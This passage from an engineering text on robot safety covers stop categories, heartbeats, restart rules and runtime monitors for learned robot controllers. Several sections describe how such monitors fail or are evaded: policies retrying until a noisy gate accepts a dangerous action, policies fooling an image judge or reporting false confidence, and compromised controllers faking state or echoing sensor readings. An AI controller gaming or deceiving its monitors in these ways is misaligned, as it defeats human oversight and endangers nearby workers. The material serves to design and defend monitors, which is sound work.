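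A Category 1 stop is usually gentler on the machine and keeps the arm on a predictable path. But when the alarm comes from a residual, it relies on the controller whose measurements are in doubt. If an encoder has failed, the controller may drive a joint the wrong way while trying to stop it. A simple protection is a timer that cuts power after a fixed delay, whether or not the arm has stopped.

An external check can cut power sooner because it measures whether the arm is slowing. If an arm moves at 1 metre per second and should brake at 5 metres per second squared, a camera whose speed readings are 50 milliseconds old should show about 0.5 metres per second after 0.15 seconds of braking. If the camera still shows 1 metre per second, the check can cut the power. By then the arm has travelled 15 centimetres without slowing, so the separation distance has to include those 15 centimetres and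 the distance the arm travels during the category 0 stop that follows.

Less serious disagreements call for milder responses. For the arm whose residual rarely exceeds 3 millimetres, a designer might choose these steps:

- **Warn:** a drift of 2 millimetres that persists for an hour sends a message to maintenance.
- **Slow:** a residual of 5 millimetres limits the arm to 250 millimetres per second.
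- **Stop:** a residual of 20 millimetres triggers a category 1 stop.
- **Cut power:** the check removes power if the arm fails to slow, or moves again after it has stopped.

The right thresholds depend on how much room the arm has to spare. NASA's Safeguard applies the same idea in two steps, warning the autopilot at one boundary and ending the flight at another.

The milder steps also take time. If the system slows the robot and waits half a second to see whether the disagreement clears, a person can walk 80 centimetres closer. A monitor should therefore stop the robot immediately if the remaining separation is too small to allow for the wait. This matters even more if the plan is to ask a human what to do. *Physical AI* points out that a robot needs a safe way to wait when the delay is longer than its safety margin allows.

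### Machines that need power to stay safe

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that automation teams should define approved exit states for a robot, so that withdrawing its authorisation triggers the correct response. For many fixed arms, the approved state can be "brakes on, power off", but three kinds of machine need a different one.

When the power fails, an arm's brakes hold its joints but not the load in its gripper. A vacuum gripper can lose suction and drop a casting on someone's foot. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes a "normal stop" that should work safely, for instance without accidentally releasing the load. A gripper held shut by a spring will keep hold of the load, but it will also keep hold of a trapped hand, so staff need a way to open the gripper and release the brakes manually.

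A drone that loses power at a height of 30 metres hits the ground at about 24 metres per second if air resistance is small. Such a fall may be acceptable over an empty field, but over a crowd the safe state has to be a controlled landing elsewhere or a parachute descent.

Humanoids are the hardest case. *Toward Certified Functional Safety* compares a Unitree G1 humanoid with a Siemens reference design for an ordinary machine. The reference design cuts power with two monitored contactors (heavy-duty switches), and its whole emergency-stop chain has a calculated rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, which comfortably meets performance level e. On the G1, balancing software has to replace the contactors, and nobody has established how often that software fails dangerously, a gap that better sensors outside the robot can't fill.

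Stopping a walking robot too abruptly can also make it fall. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step before it can stand still. The paper tentatively compares the resulting stop to category 1, but a robot that keeps its motors powered to stay upright is closer to category 2. Unlike a braked arm, it stays safe only as long as its battery, sensors and software keep working.

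A separation distance for a humanoid therefore has to allow for a fall. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) gives an average height of 163 centimetres and an average weight of 66 kilograms for current models. If such a robot toppled like a stiff, uniform rod, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second. The study, by an IEEE group, suggests a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, reshaped according to how the robot is moving. When someone enters the zone, the robot would plant both feet and shift to a posture from which it would fall away from the person if it lost power.

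The group offers this as an illustration, not a proposed rule, but it is a useful test of simpler designs. For example, the one-metre stopping distance in NVIDIA's sample application for Digit is well within the falling reach of an average humanoid. The posture is also hard to choose if there are people on both sides.

Another option is for the robot to lower itself. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that Agility's new Digit 5 can avoid a person, stop or sit down, depending on the human presence it detects. A seated robot has much less distance to fall, and if the posture is stable without power, it can then switch off its motors, which would be a true category 1 stop. However, lowering itself under control takes time and moves its limbs close to the ground, where someone's feet may be.

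Robots cannot stop safely from some states. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines the "safe-stoppable envelope" as the set of states from which a fallback controller can reliably bring the robot to a stable stance. A neural network learns to estimate whether the robot is still inside this envelope, so the system can intervene before the robot is too far off balance to stop safely. However, a learned model's estimate is not yet a certifiable guarantee.

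### When the external signal goes silent

If the check sends messages only when it detects danger, a crashed detector or a broken link can look the same as an empty room. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a message that the check sends at regular intervals even when it detects no danger. The receiver on the robot starts a timer after each heartbeat and triggers the safe response if the next one doesn't arrive in time.

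A longer timeout causes fewer false stops but delays real ones. Suppose the check sends 50 heartbeats a second and a wireless link loses 1 percent of them at random. If three losses in a row trigger a stop, a false stop happens about once every six hours. Requiring five in a row reduces that to about once in six years of continuous running, but adds 40 milliseconds of delay. At a closing speed of 2.6 metres per second, the robot and the person get 10 centimetres closer in that time. Real wireless losses tend to come in bursts, so the installer should measure how long the gaps last before choosing a timeout.

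A heartbeat sent by a separate part of the program can also give false reassurance, because it may continue after the detection software has frozen. It is better for the detection software to send a heartbeat only after processing a new image, and to include the time of that image. The message also needs a sequence number and a checksum so that the receiver can reject repeated or corrupted messages. PROFIsafe, the industrial protocol that the Siemens team used with the G1, combines numbering, a watchdog timer and a checksum.

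The team tested how the G1 responds to losing the link by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting the antenna, unplugging the wired connection and stopping the safety controller, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot came to a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but with only 12 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

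Agility Robotics added an external safety controller to an earlier Digit, but communication problems could then make the robot fall, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Agility then put a dedicated safety computer on the robot and added a category 1 stop for lost communication. An external system can determine that a humanoid should stop, but the robot has to be able to carry out the stop without outside help.

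NVIDIA's sample software shows how easily an installer can end up with a timeout that is far too long. The default limit of ten missed heartbeats already allows almost a minute of silence. The forklift example in the *Safety Core Guide* starts the receiver with a limit of 100, which at the same timings gives

5 + 99 × 5.5 = 549.5 seconds

or just over nine minutes. If the receiver doesn't acknowledge a command within three seconds, the decision maker only writes a warning to its log, and it doesn't automatically resend a command that failed to go out. The guide does say that an unresponsive receiver calls for external safety measures. An installer who copies the example commands into a working warehouse would have to supply them.

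How the robot should respond to losing the check depends on what the check was for. If the robot's own safeguards are adequate and the camera is an extra layer, the robot may reasonably continue at reduced speed. If the camera replaces a fence or allows a faster speed, the robot has to stop or restore the original safeguard.

### Authorising a restart

A stop should normally latch, meaning it stays in force after the alarm clears. In the Siemens cell, the operator has to clear the light curtain or release the emergency-stop button, then acknowledge the stop on a control panel. With any light curtain, a person can still be inside the cell when the beams are clear.

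Acknowledging the alarm is only the first step. *Physical AI* distinguishes between removing the immediate hazard, restoring the conditions for the task and resuming the task. Restarting the software does not remove the hazard or restore those conditions. An arm that stopped halfway through placing a part may have left it on the edge of a fixture, and if the program continues from the next line, the arm could push the part onto the floor.

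After a residual alarm, someone also has to find out which account was wrong. A technician can check the camera against the marker on the pillar, then move the arm slowly to a surveyed point and compare the camera's and the robot's readings with the known position. Re-registering the camera from the robot's reported positions would be quicker, but it could hide the error that caused the alarm.

The robot should restart only if both channels report that it is safe to move, which is the reverse of the "either" rule. The log should record who authorised the restart and what they found. If the cause is still unknown, the robot can run slowly inside a closed cell while technicians watch the residual, but it shouldn't go back to working near people.

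### What false stops cost

Firm figures on false stops are scarce. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reports that freezing or slowing a robot whenever someone comes near cuts productivity and makes it practically impossible to pass it a tool or share a load, but the article gives no numbers. The Siemens team planned to count false stops on the G1 but left the results to a follow-up study. The best measurements are of unnecessary slowing, such as the time Bricher and Müller saved by matching the robot's speed to its distance from people.

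If each false stop takes five minutes to investigate and reset, one per shift takes up about 1 percent of working time. A false stop after every eight minutes of running would leave the robot idle for more than a third of the shift. Few production managers would tolerate that.

Evidence on how workers respond is mostly indirect. According to IBF Solutions, one purpose of the "normal stop" in the new ISO 10218 is to reduce misuse of the emergency stop, which suggests that people have been using emergency stops for routine pauses. Bypassing a check is more serious, and it takes very little of it to undo the benefit of a second channel. Suppose the "either" system misses 0.01 percent of dangerous events while it is on, and workers switch it off for 1 percent of the time:

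0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.01%

Bypassing the check for those five minutes per shift makes the pair no better than one channel that nobody switches off. In practice the pair could be worse, because workers are most likely to bypass a check when they need to get close to the robot.

Raising the alarm threshold is the quickest way to reduce false stops, but it also increases missed detections. It is safer to record the cause of every stop and fix the most common causes, for example by shading a window or moving a camera that forklifts keep shaking. A bypass should need a key, limit the robot to a low speed and expire automatically, so nobody has to remember to switch the protection back on.

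## Checking a robot run by a learned controller

A learned controller, or policy, learns its behaviour from data instead of following written rules. Many recent ones are vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint readings, and output a short sequence of motion commands called an action chunk, often about a second long.

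Engineers can certify a short written program because they can work through everything it might do. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard tool, model checking. The engineer writes a requirement, such as "the robot never enters the conference room while it is occupied", in a formal language. Software then explores every possible run of a simplified model of the program and either confirms that the model meets the requirement or produces a run that breaks it.

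Checking that a controller meets a safety requirement is very hard when the controller is a network with billions of learned numbers. No line in the network corresponds to a rule such as "stop if someone is within a metre", so a reviewer has nothing to compare with the requirement. Testing every input is also impractical, because a single colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values, each with 256 possible levels. Manganaris and colleagues add that these networks generalise poorly to situations unlike their training data, and that small, deliberate changes to an input can cause wrong outputs.

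These models also fail far too often for a safety function. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting their failures, reports that they succeed at 80 to 90 percent of familiar tasks but only 30 to 60 percent of new ones. Newer models do better, but developers retrain them often, and a certificate for the earlier network does not show that the retrained one is safe.

### A trusted fallback

Robots run by a learned controller are usually checked with the Simplex pattern, which control engineers published in the 1990s. An unverified controller operates the robot, a trusted fallback can only keep it safe, and a switch changes between them. NASA's Safeguard follows this pattern, with a power cut as the fallback. Engineers have to certify only the fallback and the switch. Runtime assurance is the general name for monitoring an unverified controller this way during operation.

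The switch has to act while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose a policy moves an arm toward a boundary at 1 metre per second, the switch makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes slow the arm at 5 metres per second squared. The switch may accept another 0.1 seconds of motion only if the arm could still stop afterwards:

v × 0.1 + v² / 2a = 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 m

When the arm is 25 centimetres from the boundary, the switch accepts the command. A tenth of a second later the arm is 15 centimetres away, so the switch rejects the next command and brakes, and the arm stops 5 centimetres inside the boundary. The switch needs no information about how the policy produced the command, or even whether the policy is a neural network.

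A check that only inspects commands before the robot carries them out will miss anything that goes wrong afterwards. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested a separate supervision layer in 1,000 randomised simulated trials. It intercepted 96.2 percent of unauthorised actions, and methods that filtered commands in advance did equally well. When conditions drifted during execution, however, the filters detected nothing, while the supervision layer, which kept monitoring, had a detection rate of 61.3 percent. Even with this monitoring, 22.2 percent of the unsafe runs continued.

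### What the monitor looks at

Monitors for learned controllers fall into three families, according to the evidence they use.

Some checks monitor the policy itself. *SAFE* describes a small network that takes the policy's internal features, the numbers in its last layer before it produces a command, and turns them into a failure score. In failing runs these features tend to drift into the same region, whatever the task. The network adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

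On simulated tasks that the detector had not trained on, a failed run got a higher score than a successful one about 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The developers set the alarm threshold from successful runs, using a statistical method that limits how often a new successful run will trigger an alarm. The method doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses. It also assumes that new runs resemble those used to set the threshold, which is doubtful for a new task.

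Another method in this family compares the policy's successive plans. A policy might plan 16 steps, carry out 8 and plan again, so that two plans cover the same 8 steps. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) describes STAC, which samples many plans each time and measures how much their distribution over the shared steps has changed. Large changes suggest that the policy has become erratic. In the *SAFE* comparison, STAC scored about 65 percent on new tasks. This probably understates its performance, because the comparison used only 10 sampled plans at each step instead of the original 256.

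STAC can't detect a policy that is consistently wrong, such as one that keeps pushing steadily at a jammed drawer. Its developers therefore paired it with a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, to check whether the task is progressing. They call the combination Sentinel. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a later account of the same system, presents its main idea as using one detector for erratic behaviour and another for lack of progress.

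The vision-language model belongs to the second family, which judges images. *Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) turns the judgement into generated code that checks geometric constraints. When a robot carries a lobster in a pan, for example, a large distance between lobster and pan means the robot has dropped the lobster, and a steep tilt of the pan means it is about to. A person can easily read and check these constraints, but the positions they use still come from images.

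Checks in the third family compare measured state with a physical limit. They include speed and separation monitoring, as well as barrier functions and reachability shields, which appear later in this section. The measurements can come from sensors that the policy never uses.

| Evidence | Shares the policy's cameras? | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Internal features (SAFE) | Yes | A person the cameras don't show |
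| Consistency of plans (STAC) | Yes, through the plans | The same person, and steady mistakes |
| Images judged by a model or generated code | Usually, unless it has its own | Anything hidden, and a policy that has learned to fool the judge |
| Position and speed against a limit | No, if outside sensors supply them | Dropped objects and other failures within the limit |
| Distance to people against a limit | No, if outside sensors supply it | People those sensors don't detect |

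Suppose the carton from the first section hides a person from the robot's wrist camera. The policy plans as if nobody were there, yet its internal features look normal and its plans are consistent. A vision-language model given the same image detects only the carton. Adding more monitors that use this camera doesn't help, because only a sensor with another view can reveal the person.

Measured state has its own gaps, as a direct comparison shows. Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *WAtcher*, built a monitor called Safe-Guard for a policy that can generate images of what a planned chunk will lead to. Safe-Guard looks at the current and predicted images, the robot's state and the commands, then either lets the chunk run or makes the arm retreat. They trained it on about 25,000 labelled examples, many of them deliberately hazardous, and compared it with other monitors on 300 questions. The score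 is the average of the share of hazards detected and the share of safe chunks accepted:

| Monitor | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, without special training | 63.3% |
| GPT-6-Astra, without special training | 72.5% |
| Geometric collision check | 75.3% |
| Detector on internal features, in the style of SAFE | 83.5% |
| Safe-Guard | 94.2% |

The geometric check does poorly here because many of the hazards aren't collisions. In 400 simulated trials, the policy alone caused 52 unintended contacts and 56 dropped or falling objects. A geometric check with exact knowledge of the scene cut the contacts to 11 but the falls only to 49. Safe-Guard, which uses images, did better on falls, cutting them to 25, but the overall totals imply that it left about 18 contacts.

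The geometric check worked less well with real measurements. On a UR7e, a smaller relative of the UR10e, Shan and colleagues staged 60 runs with hazards. The hazard occurred in 43 runs with no monitor, 19 with a collision check based on a depth camera, and 6 with Safe-Guard. In a larger test, however, Safe-Guard missed 7.5 percent of the hazards, and its score fell to 75.9 percent on unfamiliar tasks. A monitor like this is useful for preventing spilled parts and broken cups, but it can't replace a safety function that protects people.

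### Ten tries at a five percent test

A learned controller often makes several proposals before the monitor accepts one. For instance, after Safe-Guard rejects a chunk, the arm retreats and the policy proposes another. In September 2026, Wan, Xie and colleagues showed in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that retrying can make a seemingly reliable monitor unreliable. They call the monitor a gate because it controls which actions reach the motors.

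Suppose the gate tests each proposal with a noisy measurement and wrongly accepts a dangerous one 5 percent of the time. A policy that wants to reach past a person proposes ten paths, all of them dangerous. If the test errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

With fifty tries, the probability that at least one path passes the gate is 0.92. The policy can defeat the gate unintentionally by proposing different paths until one passes.

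The figure depends on how the errors are related. If the gate tests every path against one frozen measurement and the same error affects all ten tests, the probability stays at 5 percent. In the worst case, no two errors occur together, and the probability is 10 × 5 percent, or 50 percent. Shan and colleagues limit the problem in simulation by stopping the robot after three rejections in a row. With a 7.5 percent miss rate and independent errors, there would still be a 21 percent chance that at least one of three dangerous proposals gets through.

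A designer could make each test strict enough to accept only 0.5 percent of dangerous proposals. The chance of accepting at least one in ten tries would then stay below 5 percent, but the designer would have to limit the policy to ten tries.

Wan and colleagues propose a different kind of gate, which calculates the whole set of acceptable actions before it receives any proposal. For example, a gate might limit an arm's speed near a person. If the sensor measures a distance of 1 metre, and its error is almost always below 10 centimetres, the gate calculates the highest speed that would be safe at 0.9 metres. The set contains every speed up to that limit. The policy can't improve its chances of getting a dangerous speed accepted by making more proposals, because the set contains a dangerous speed only if the person is actually closer than 0.9 metres.

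They prove that this is the right thing to control. For a given gate, the highest probability that any policy could get a dangerous action through equals the probability that the set contains one. That holds even for a policy that knows the robot's true state and the sensor's errors. Over a whole period of operation, the chance of breaking the safety limit is at most

Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η

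Γ is the chance that the true state is ever outside the range the gate allows for. Each ε is the chance that the gate miscalculates the set at one decision, and η is the chance that the fallback or the safety analysis behind it fails. If the gate calculates the set with a fixed, verified procedure, every ε is zero. Then, with Γ at 1 in 10,000 per shift and η at 1 in 100,000, the total is 1.1 in 10,000, whichever policy is running.

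Developers can therefore retrain or replace the policy without repeating the safety analysis. A worse policy will trigger the fallback more often and get less done, but the bound stays the same. The original Simplex pattern is the special case in which the controller makes one proposal at a time and the switch has exact state information.

The result depends on conditions that are easy to violate. The policy's commands must reach the motors only through the gate, which is the same requirement as giving an external check its own path to the brakes. The gate also must not relax its limits based on anything the policy reports. If it skips the calculation whenever the policy reports high confidence, a badly trained policy can avoid the check by reporting high confidence every time.

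Γ has to cover all the measured quantities at the same time, throughout the whole period. For example, a check might measure six joint angles, six joint speeds and one distance to a person. If each has its own 95 percent range and the errors are independent, all thirteen are within range only 51 percent of the time (0.95¹³).

### When two situations look the same

A certified set is only useful if the measurements are good enough to leave some actions in it. Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on every possible gate. Take two states of the world and one action that is safe in the first but dangerous in the second. Then

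α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the chance that the gate's set contains a dangerous action in the dangerous state, and β is the chance that the gate refuses the action in the safe state. δ measures how well the sensors distinguish the two states. It is 0 if the sensors give the same readings in both states and 1 if the readings never overlap.

The gate's decision depends on the state only through its readings, so its probability of accepting the action differs between the two states by at most δ. It accepts with probability at least 1 − β in the safe state and at most α in the dangerous one. Hence 1 − β ≤ α + δ, which rearranges to the stated inequality.

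The wrist camera gives the same picture whether or not a person is behind the carton, so δ is 0. A gate that relies on this camera alone and accepts a dangerous move no more than 1 percent of the time must refuse the same move at least 99 percent of the time when nobody is there. No training or software can improve on that. Adding a ceiling camera that detects 95 percent of hidden people and gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time raises δ to 0.94. A gate that refuses the move only when the ceiling camera raises an alarm has an α of 5 percent and a β of 1 percent. These values of δ, α and β add up to 1, so no gate using these two cameras can achieve a lower total of α and β.

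The same bound shows what a more precise sensor buys. Suppose a robot may keep its speed if a person is 1.10 metres away but not if the person is 1.00 metre away. For normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of σ and two states a distance D apart,

δ = 2Φ(D / 2σ) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With D at 10 centimetres and α fixed at 1 percent, the results for one reading are:

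| Sensor error σ | δ | Refusals when safe, at least | Refusals with the best possible threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.38 | 61% | 91% |
| 5 cm | 0.68 | 31% | 63% |
| 2 cm | 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The third column gives what the general inequality requires, and the last column gives what the best gate can achieve with normal errors, which is worse. With the 10-centimetre sensor, the robot slows down needlessly nine times in ten when a person stands at 1.10 metres. With the 2-centimetre sensor, it does so once in about 270 decisions, at the same level of risk. A better sensor therefore mainly improves productivity, provided the designer has fixed the risk in advance. Two distances one centimetre apart would still produce similar readings, so the uncertain zone gets narrower but doesn't disappear.

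Averaging 25 independent readings from the 10-centimetre sensor would also reduce the error to 2 centimetres, but it would add the delay described earlier.

If the sensors can't distinguish two states, a designer still has three options that don't require the gate to determine which one is real. The designer can rule out the dangerous state in advance, for example with a fence that keeps people from getting behind the carton. The robot can restrict itself to actions that are safe in both states, such as moving slowly, or it can hand over to the fallback.

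### A barrier monitor on a simulated arm

A barrier function can bound the chance that a robot will ever leave its safe region. The function, B, assigns each state a value that is never negative and is at least 1 everywhere outside the region. If the average value of B never rises from one step to the next, the chance of ever leaving the region is at most B's starting value. For example, a robot that starts at B = 0.05 has at most a 5 percent chance of leaving.

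For a robot with a learned controller, engineers usually have to learn B from data as well, and it may stop being valid when a motor wears or a load changes. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, published a way in October to detect this during operation. Their monitor treats each step as a bet that B will rise. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it at every step by

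1 + λ × (change in B)

where λ is the size of the bet. If B is valid, the bets don't pay off on average, and the chance that the score ever reaches 10 is at most 1 in 10. A high score is therefore evidence that B no longer describes the robot. With the simplest rule for λ, the score is just the current B divided by the starting B, so a rise from 0.05 to 0.5 sets off the alarm. Cao and colleagues instead adjust λ to recent changes and don't bet while B is falling, so a good start to the run can't cancel out later evidence of trouble.

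The monitor was tested in a simulator on a robot arm controlled by π0.5, a vision-language-action model. The arm had three tasks, each attempted from ten starting positions: opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. The safe region was a box around the workspace. Each of 180 runs included one of six faults, which either rotated the policy's commands or pushed the robot's hand sideways with a constant force. When the monitor raised an alarm, the simulated robot stopped and locked its brakes.

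Without the monitor, the arm left the box in 83 of the 180 faulty runs. With it, that happened in 19. Each fault had 30 runs:

| Fault | Left the box without the stop | Left the box with the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Commands rotated by 90° | 12 | 2 |
| Commands rotated by 137° | 15 | 5 |
| Commands rotated by 180° | 24 | 5 |
| Rotated by 90°, small commands ignored | 12 | 0 |
| Constant push of 10 newtons | 0 | 0 |
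| Constant push of 25 newtons | 20 | 7 |

Most misses came from fast exits. In some runs the arm left the box after 35 to 39 steps, just under two seconds, before the score had grown enough to trigger the alarm. The results also depended heavily on the alarm threshold, which was set here to make early alarms easier. The arm left the box in 40 runs with a constant threshold, and in 65 with a setting that requires more evidence early in the run.

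The sensitive setting weakens the guarantee against false alarms. Cao and colleagues' formula then allows a false alarm in up to 27 percent of runs. None of the 30 runs without a fault set one off, but with so few runs, the true rate could still be almost 10 percent. The stop also didn't help the policy complete its tasks. The policy completed 12 of the 180 faulty runs without the stop and 10 with it. When Cao and colleagues used the recorded runs to correct the policy's commands, it completed 101 and left the box once.

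The test was also easier than monitoring a robot in a real factory, because the monitor received 134 values directly from the simulator, including the position of every joint and object, with no noise or delay and nothing hidden from view. On a real robot, these values would have to come from encoders, which have the faults described earlier, or from outside sensors, which have their own errors.

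When the limit is a simple box, a designer should also consider a plain boundary check that leaves room for braking, like the one in the Simplex example. This check doesn't have to accumulate evidence, so it should catch the fast exits. Barrier functions are more attractive when the safe region has no simple shape, for instance when safety depends on speed, posture and load together.

### Shields that predict where people can reach

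A reachability shield calculates everywhere the robot and a person could be in the next few moments, and allows a motion only if they can't come into contact. Thumm and Althoff built one for a policy that learns by trial and error, and tested it in simulation with recorded human movements (*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, 2022). The shield also helped the policy learn, because collisions no longer ended its practice runs early.

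In each control cycle, the shield takes the policy's next short piece of motion and adds a braking manoeuvre that brings the robot to a full stop. It then calculates the space that each part of the arm will sweep through before stopping, and the space that each part of the person's body could reach in that time. If the two don't overlap, the robot carries out the short piece. If they do, it carries out the braking manoeuvre verified in the previous cycle. The robot starts at rest and always has a verified way to stop, so by induction it remains safe as long as the assumptions hold.

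The person's reachable space grows quickly. If the measurement is 50 milliseconds old, the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop, and the measured position may be off by 2 centimetres, each body part could be anywhere within

1.6 × (0.05 + 0.30) + 0.02 = 0.58 m

of its measured position. This resembles the calculation of the protective separation distance, but the shield repeats it for each body part and for the actual path of the arm. A person can therefore stand close to the arm without stopping it, as long as it moves slowly enough or in another direction.

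*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a way to make the robot brake less often. When a command would make the shield intervene, the system replaces it with a safer one or adjusts it, so the arm moves away from the person's reachable space instead of stopping. The researchers trained policies on a reaching task in simulation and then ran them on a real Schunk arm. Changing the commands this way cut interventions by a factor of 10, to around 0.25 percent, with little or no loss of performance.

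*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) extended the shield to allow contact. A motion-tracking system measured where the person was. If contact is possible, the shield checks whether the arm could clamp a body part against a table, a wall or another part of the robot. It rules out clamping if the gap is always wider than the body part, or if every relevant point on the arm is moving away from the surface. The robot may then move faster. Otherwise it has to keep its kinetic energy below the stricter limit for clamping. In the experiments, the energy stayed below the limits, and the robot worked significantly faster than with earlier methods.

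This is close to what an external check should be, since the tracker follows the person without using the policy's cameras. But the shield has no independent measurement of the arm. It calculates the arm's position and speed from the robot's own joint data and geometric model, so if the model left out a gripper, the predicted motion would leave it out too.

For their proof, Thumm and colleagues also assume that the tracker always measures a person's posture with limited error and delay, that no body part approaches the robot faster than 1.6 metres per second, and that people don't actively move into a harmful contact. People sometimes exceed that speed. If the tracker loses someone completely, the shield can't calculate the space that person could reach.

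### A machine-checked monitor

A monitor's decision logic is often small enough for a computer to check proofs about it. Rashid (2026), in *LEANSAFEHRC*, wrote a monitor in Lean 4, a programming language that also checks proofs. The proofs apply directly to the program that runs, so there is no separate mathematical model that might differ from the code.

The monitor receives the distance to a person, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether a person is present and whether someone has signalled an emergency. It compares the three measurements with set limits and assigns one of four risk levels, each with its own response:

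| Risk level | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Person beyond the warning distance | Continue |
| Warning | Person within the warning distance, or speed too high | Slow down |
| Danger | Person within the stopping distance, or force too high | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency signal | Emergency stop |

Rashid proved that for every possible input, the monitor chooses a response that the policy in this table permits. It lets the robot continue at normal speed only when the risk level is safe, and it never chooses a more drastic response than the risk level requires. Ordinary testing could have checked only some of these inputs. Rashid also ran the monitor on seven example situations covering all four risk levels, and it gave the expected response each time. The monitor has not yet run on a robot or with live sensor data.

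These proofs are useful because a mistake in a few lines of decision logic could disable the whole check. But a proof about a monitor's logic assumes that its inputs are correct. In one of the seven situations, nobody is present and the robot continues. If a camera misses a worker standing beside the arm, the monitor receives that same input and, as proved, lets the robot continue.

The same applies to the limits that people enter. Rashid's theorems hold for every configuration, so they would still hold if an installer set the stopping distance to 10 centimetres instead of 1 metre. The robot would then keep moving, at reduced speed, toward a person half a metre away.

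## Guarding against false data and misleading appearances

A statistical test on residuals assumes that wrong readings are accidental: noise pushes a measurement in either direction about equally often, and an encoder is no more likely to fail when someone is standing next to the arm. These assumptions no longer hold if an intruder has altered the robot's software, if an operator gains by misreporting where a robot has been, or if training has rewarded a policy for looking successful on camera. False readings can then look normal and occur just when a correct reading matters most.

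### A controller that reports a false state

Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues examined a caged six-axis arm made by ABB in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017). They altered the operator's handheld display to show the motors off and the robot in manual mode, while the motors were on and the robot was in automatic mode. A technician who believed the display could have walked up to an arm that was ready to move.

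A residual test on position would not have caught this, because the false information was about the motors and the mode, and an arm that is standing still can report its position correctly. A lamp wired directly to the motors' power supply would have exposed it, since the lamp lights whenever power reaches the motors, regardless of what the display shows.

Quarta and colleagues recommend that the controller no longer rely on the handheld unit, and that it require a person to operate a switch wired directly to it before any critical change of state. On the arm they tested, the emergency stop was also wired to a safety board that users can't reprogram, so a worker who noticed something odd could still have stopped the robot. They had no access to ABB's YuMi, which works beside people without a cage, but they found evidence in its software that the switch between manual and automatic mode was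 not physical.

They also changed a control setting, which made the arm stray from a straight path by just under 2 millimetres. Infrared cameras accurate to a few tenths of a millimetre could detect this deviation, but ordinary cameras with errors of 10 to 20 millimetres could not. The paper proposes that manufacturers and customers digitally sign software and settings, so that the controller rejects anything without a valid signature. This wouldn't stop an authorised technician from signing settings that contain the wrong gripper length.

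If a compromised controller can read an external check's measurements, it could report the same figures back and keep the residual at zero. The check should therefore not send its measurements to the controller, and it should compare them directly with the safety limits as well as with the robot's report.

In 2017, none of the robot safety standards explicitly covered cyber threats, and more than half of the 20 specialists who answered the team's survey did not consider attacks realistic. ABB has since fixed most of the flaws the team reported. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025 Robots and Robotic Devices Safety*, the new edition adds cybersecurity requirements where they affect the safety of industrial robots. But a new standard does little for robot arms already in service. *Security of controlled manufacturing systems in the connected factory*, a follow-up to the 2017 work, points out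 that factories often can't replace old devices promptly, and that these devices were designed to trust other components and the network. Anyone adding a check to an existing cell should assume that any figure from the controller could be false.

### Proving where a robot is by radio

Operators sometimes have a reason to misreport where their robots have been. A customer may pay a delivery company for each visit its robots make, or a city may fine the company when a robot enters a closed street. The robot's own GPS log is weak evidence because the operator can usually change it.

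Distance bounding replaces the robot's claim with a time measurement. A fixed radio station sends the robot a random number. The robot combines it with a secret value that it has already committed to, and sends the result back at once. Because the robot can't predict the number, it can't answer early. It then proves its identity with a secret key. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, c, so

distance ≤ c × (round-trip time − processing time) / 2

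If the answer takes 200 nanoseconds and the robot needs at least 20 of those to process the number, the robot is at most 27 metres away. Each nanosecond of timing error changes this limit by 15 centimetres.

The station has to set the processing time itself, using the shortest time any such device could need. A dishonest robot that reported its own processing time could overstate it and appear closer than it is. *Secure Positioning in Wireless Networks* (Čapkun and Hubaux, 2006) therefore reserves self-reported processing times for devices that trust each other. Without that trust, the robot needs special hardware that can answer within a few nanoseconds.

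The result is only an upper limit on the distance, because a robot can always delay its answer and seem farther away. An answer that is 10 nanoseconds late adds 1.5 metres. *Secure Ranging with IEEE 802.15.4z HRP UWB* (2023), which deals with an ultra-wideband radio standard, defines ranging as secure if the measured distance is never less than the true one, even when someone is manipulating the signals. So a single station can prove that a robot has come to a loading dock, but it can't prove that a robot is keeping the protective separation distance from a person, where overestimating the distance is the dangerous error.

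Several stations around the robot can verify its position. If three stations form a triangle, a robot can't falsely claim a position inside it, because the robot would have to appear closer to at least one station than it really is. Suppose no station were closer to the claimed position than to the true one. Then all three stations, and therefore the whole triangle, would lie either on the line midway between the two positions or on the true position's side of it. This is impossible because the claimed position is inside the triangle and on the other side of the line.

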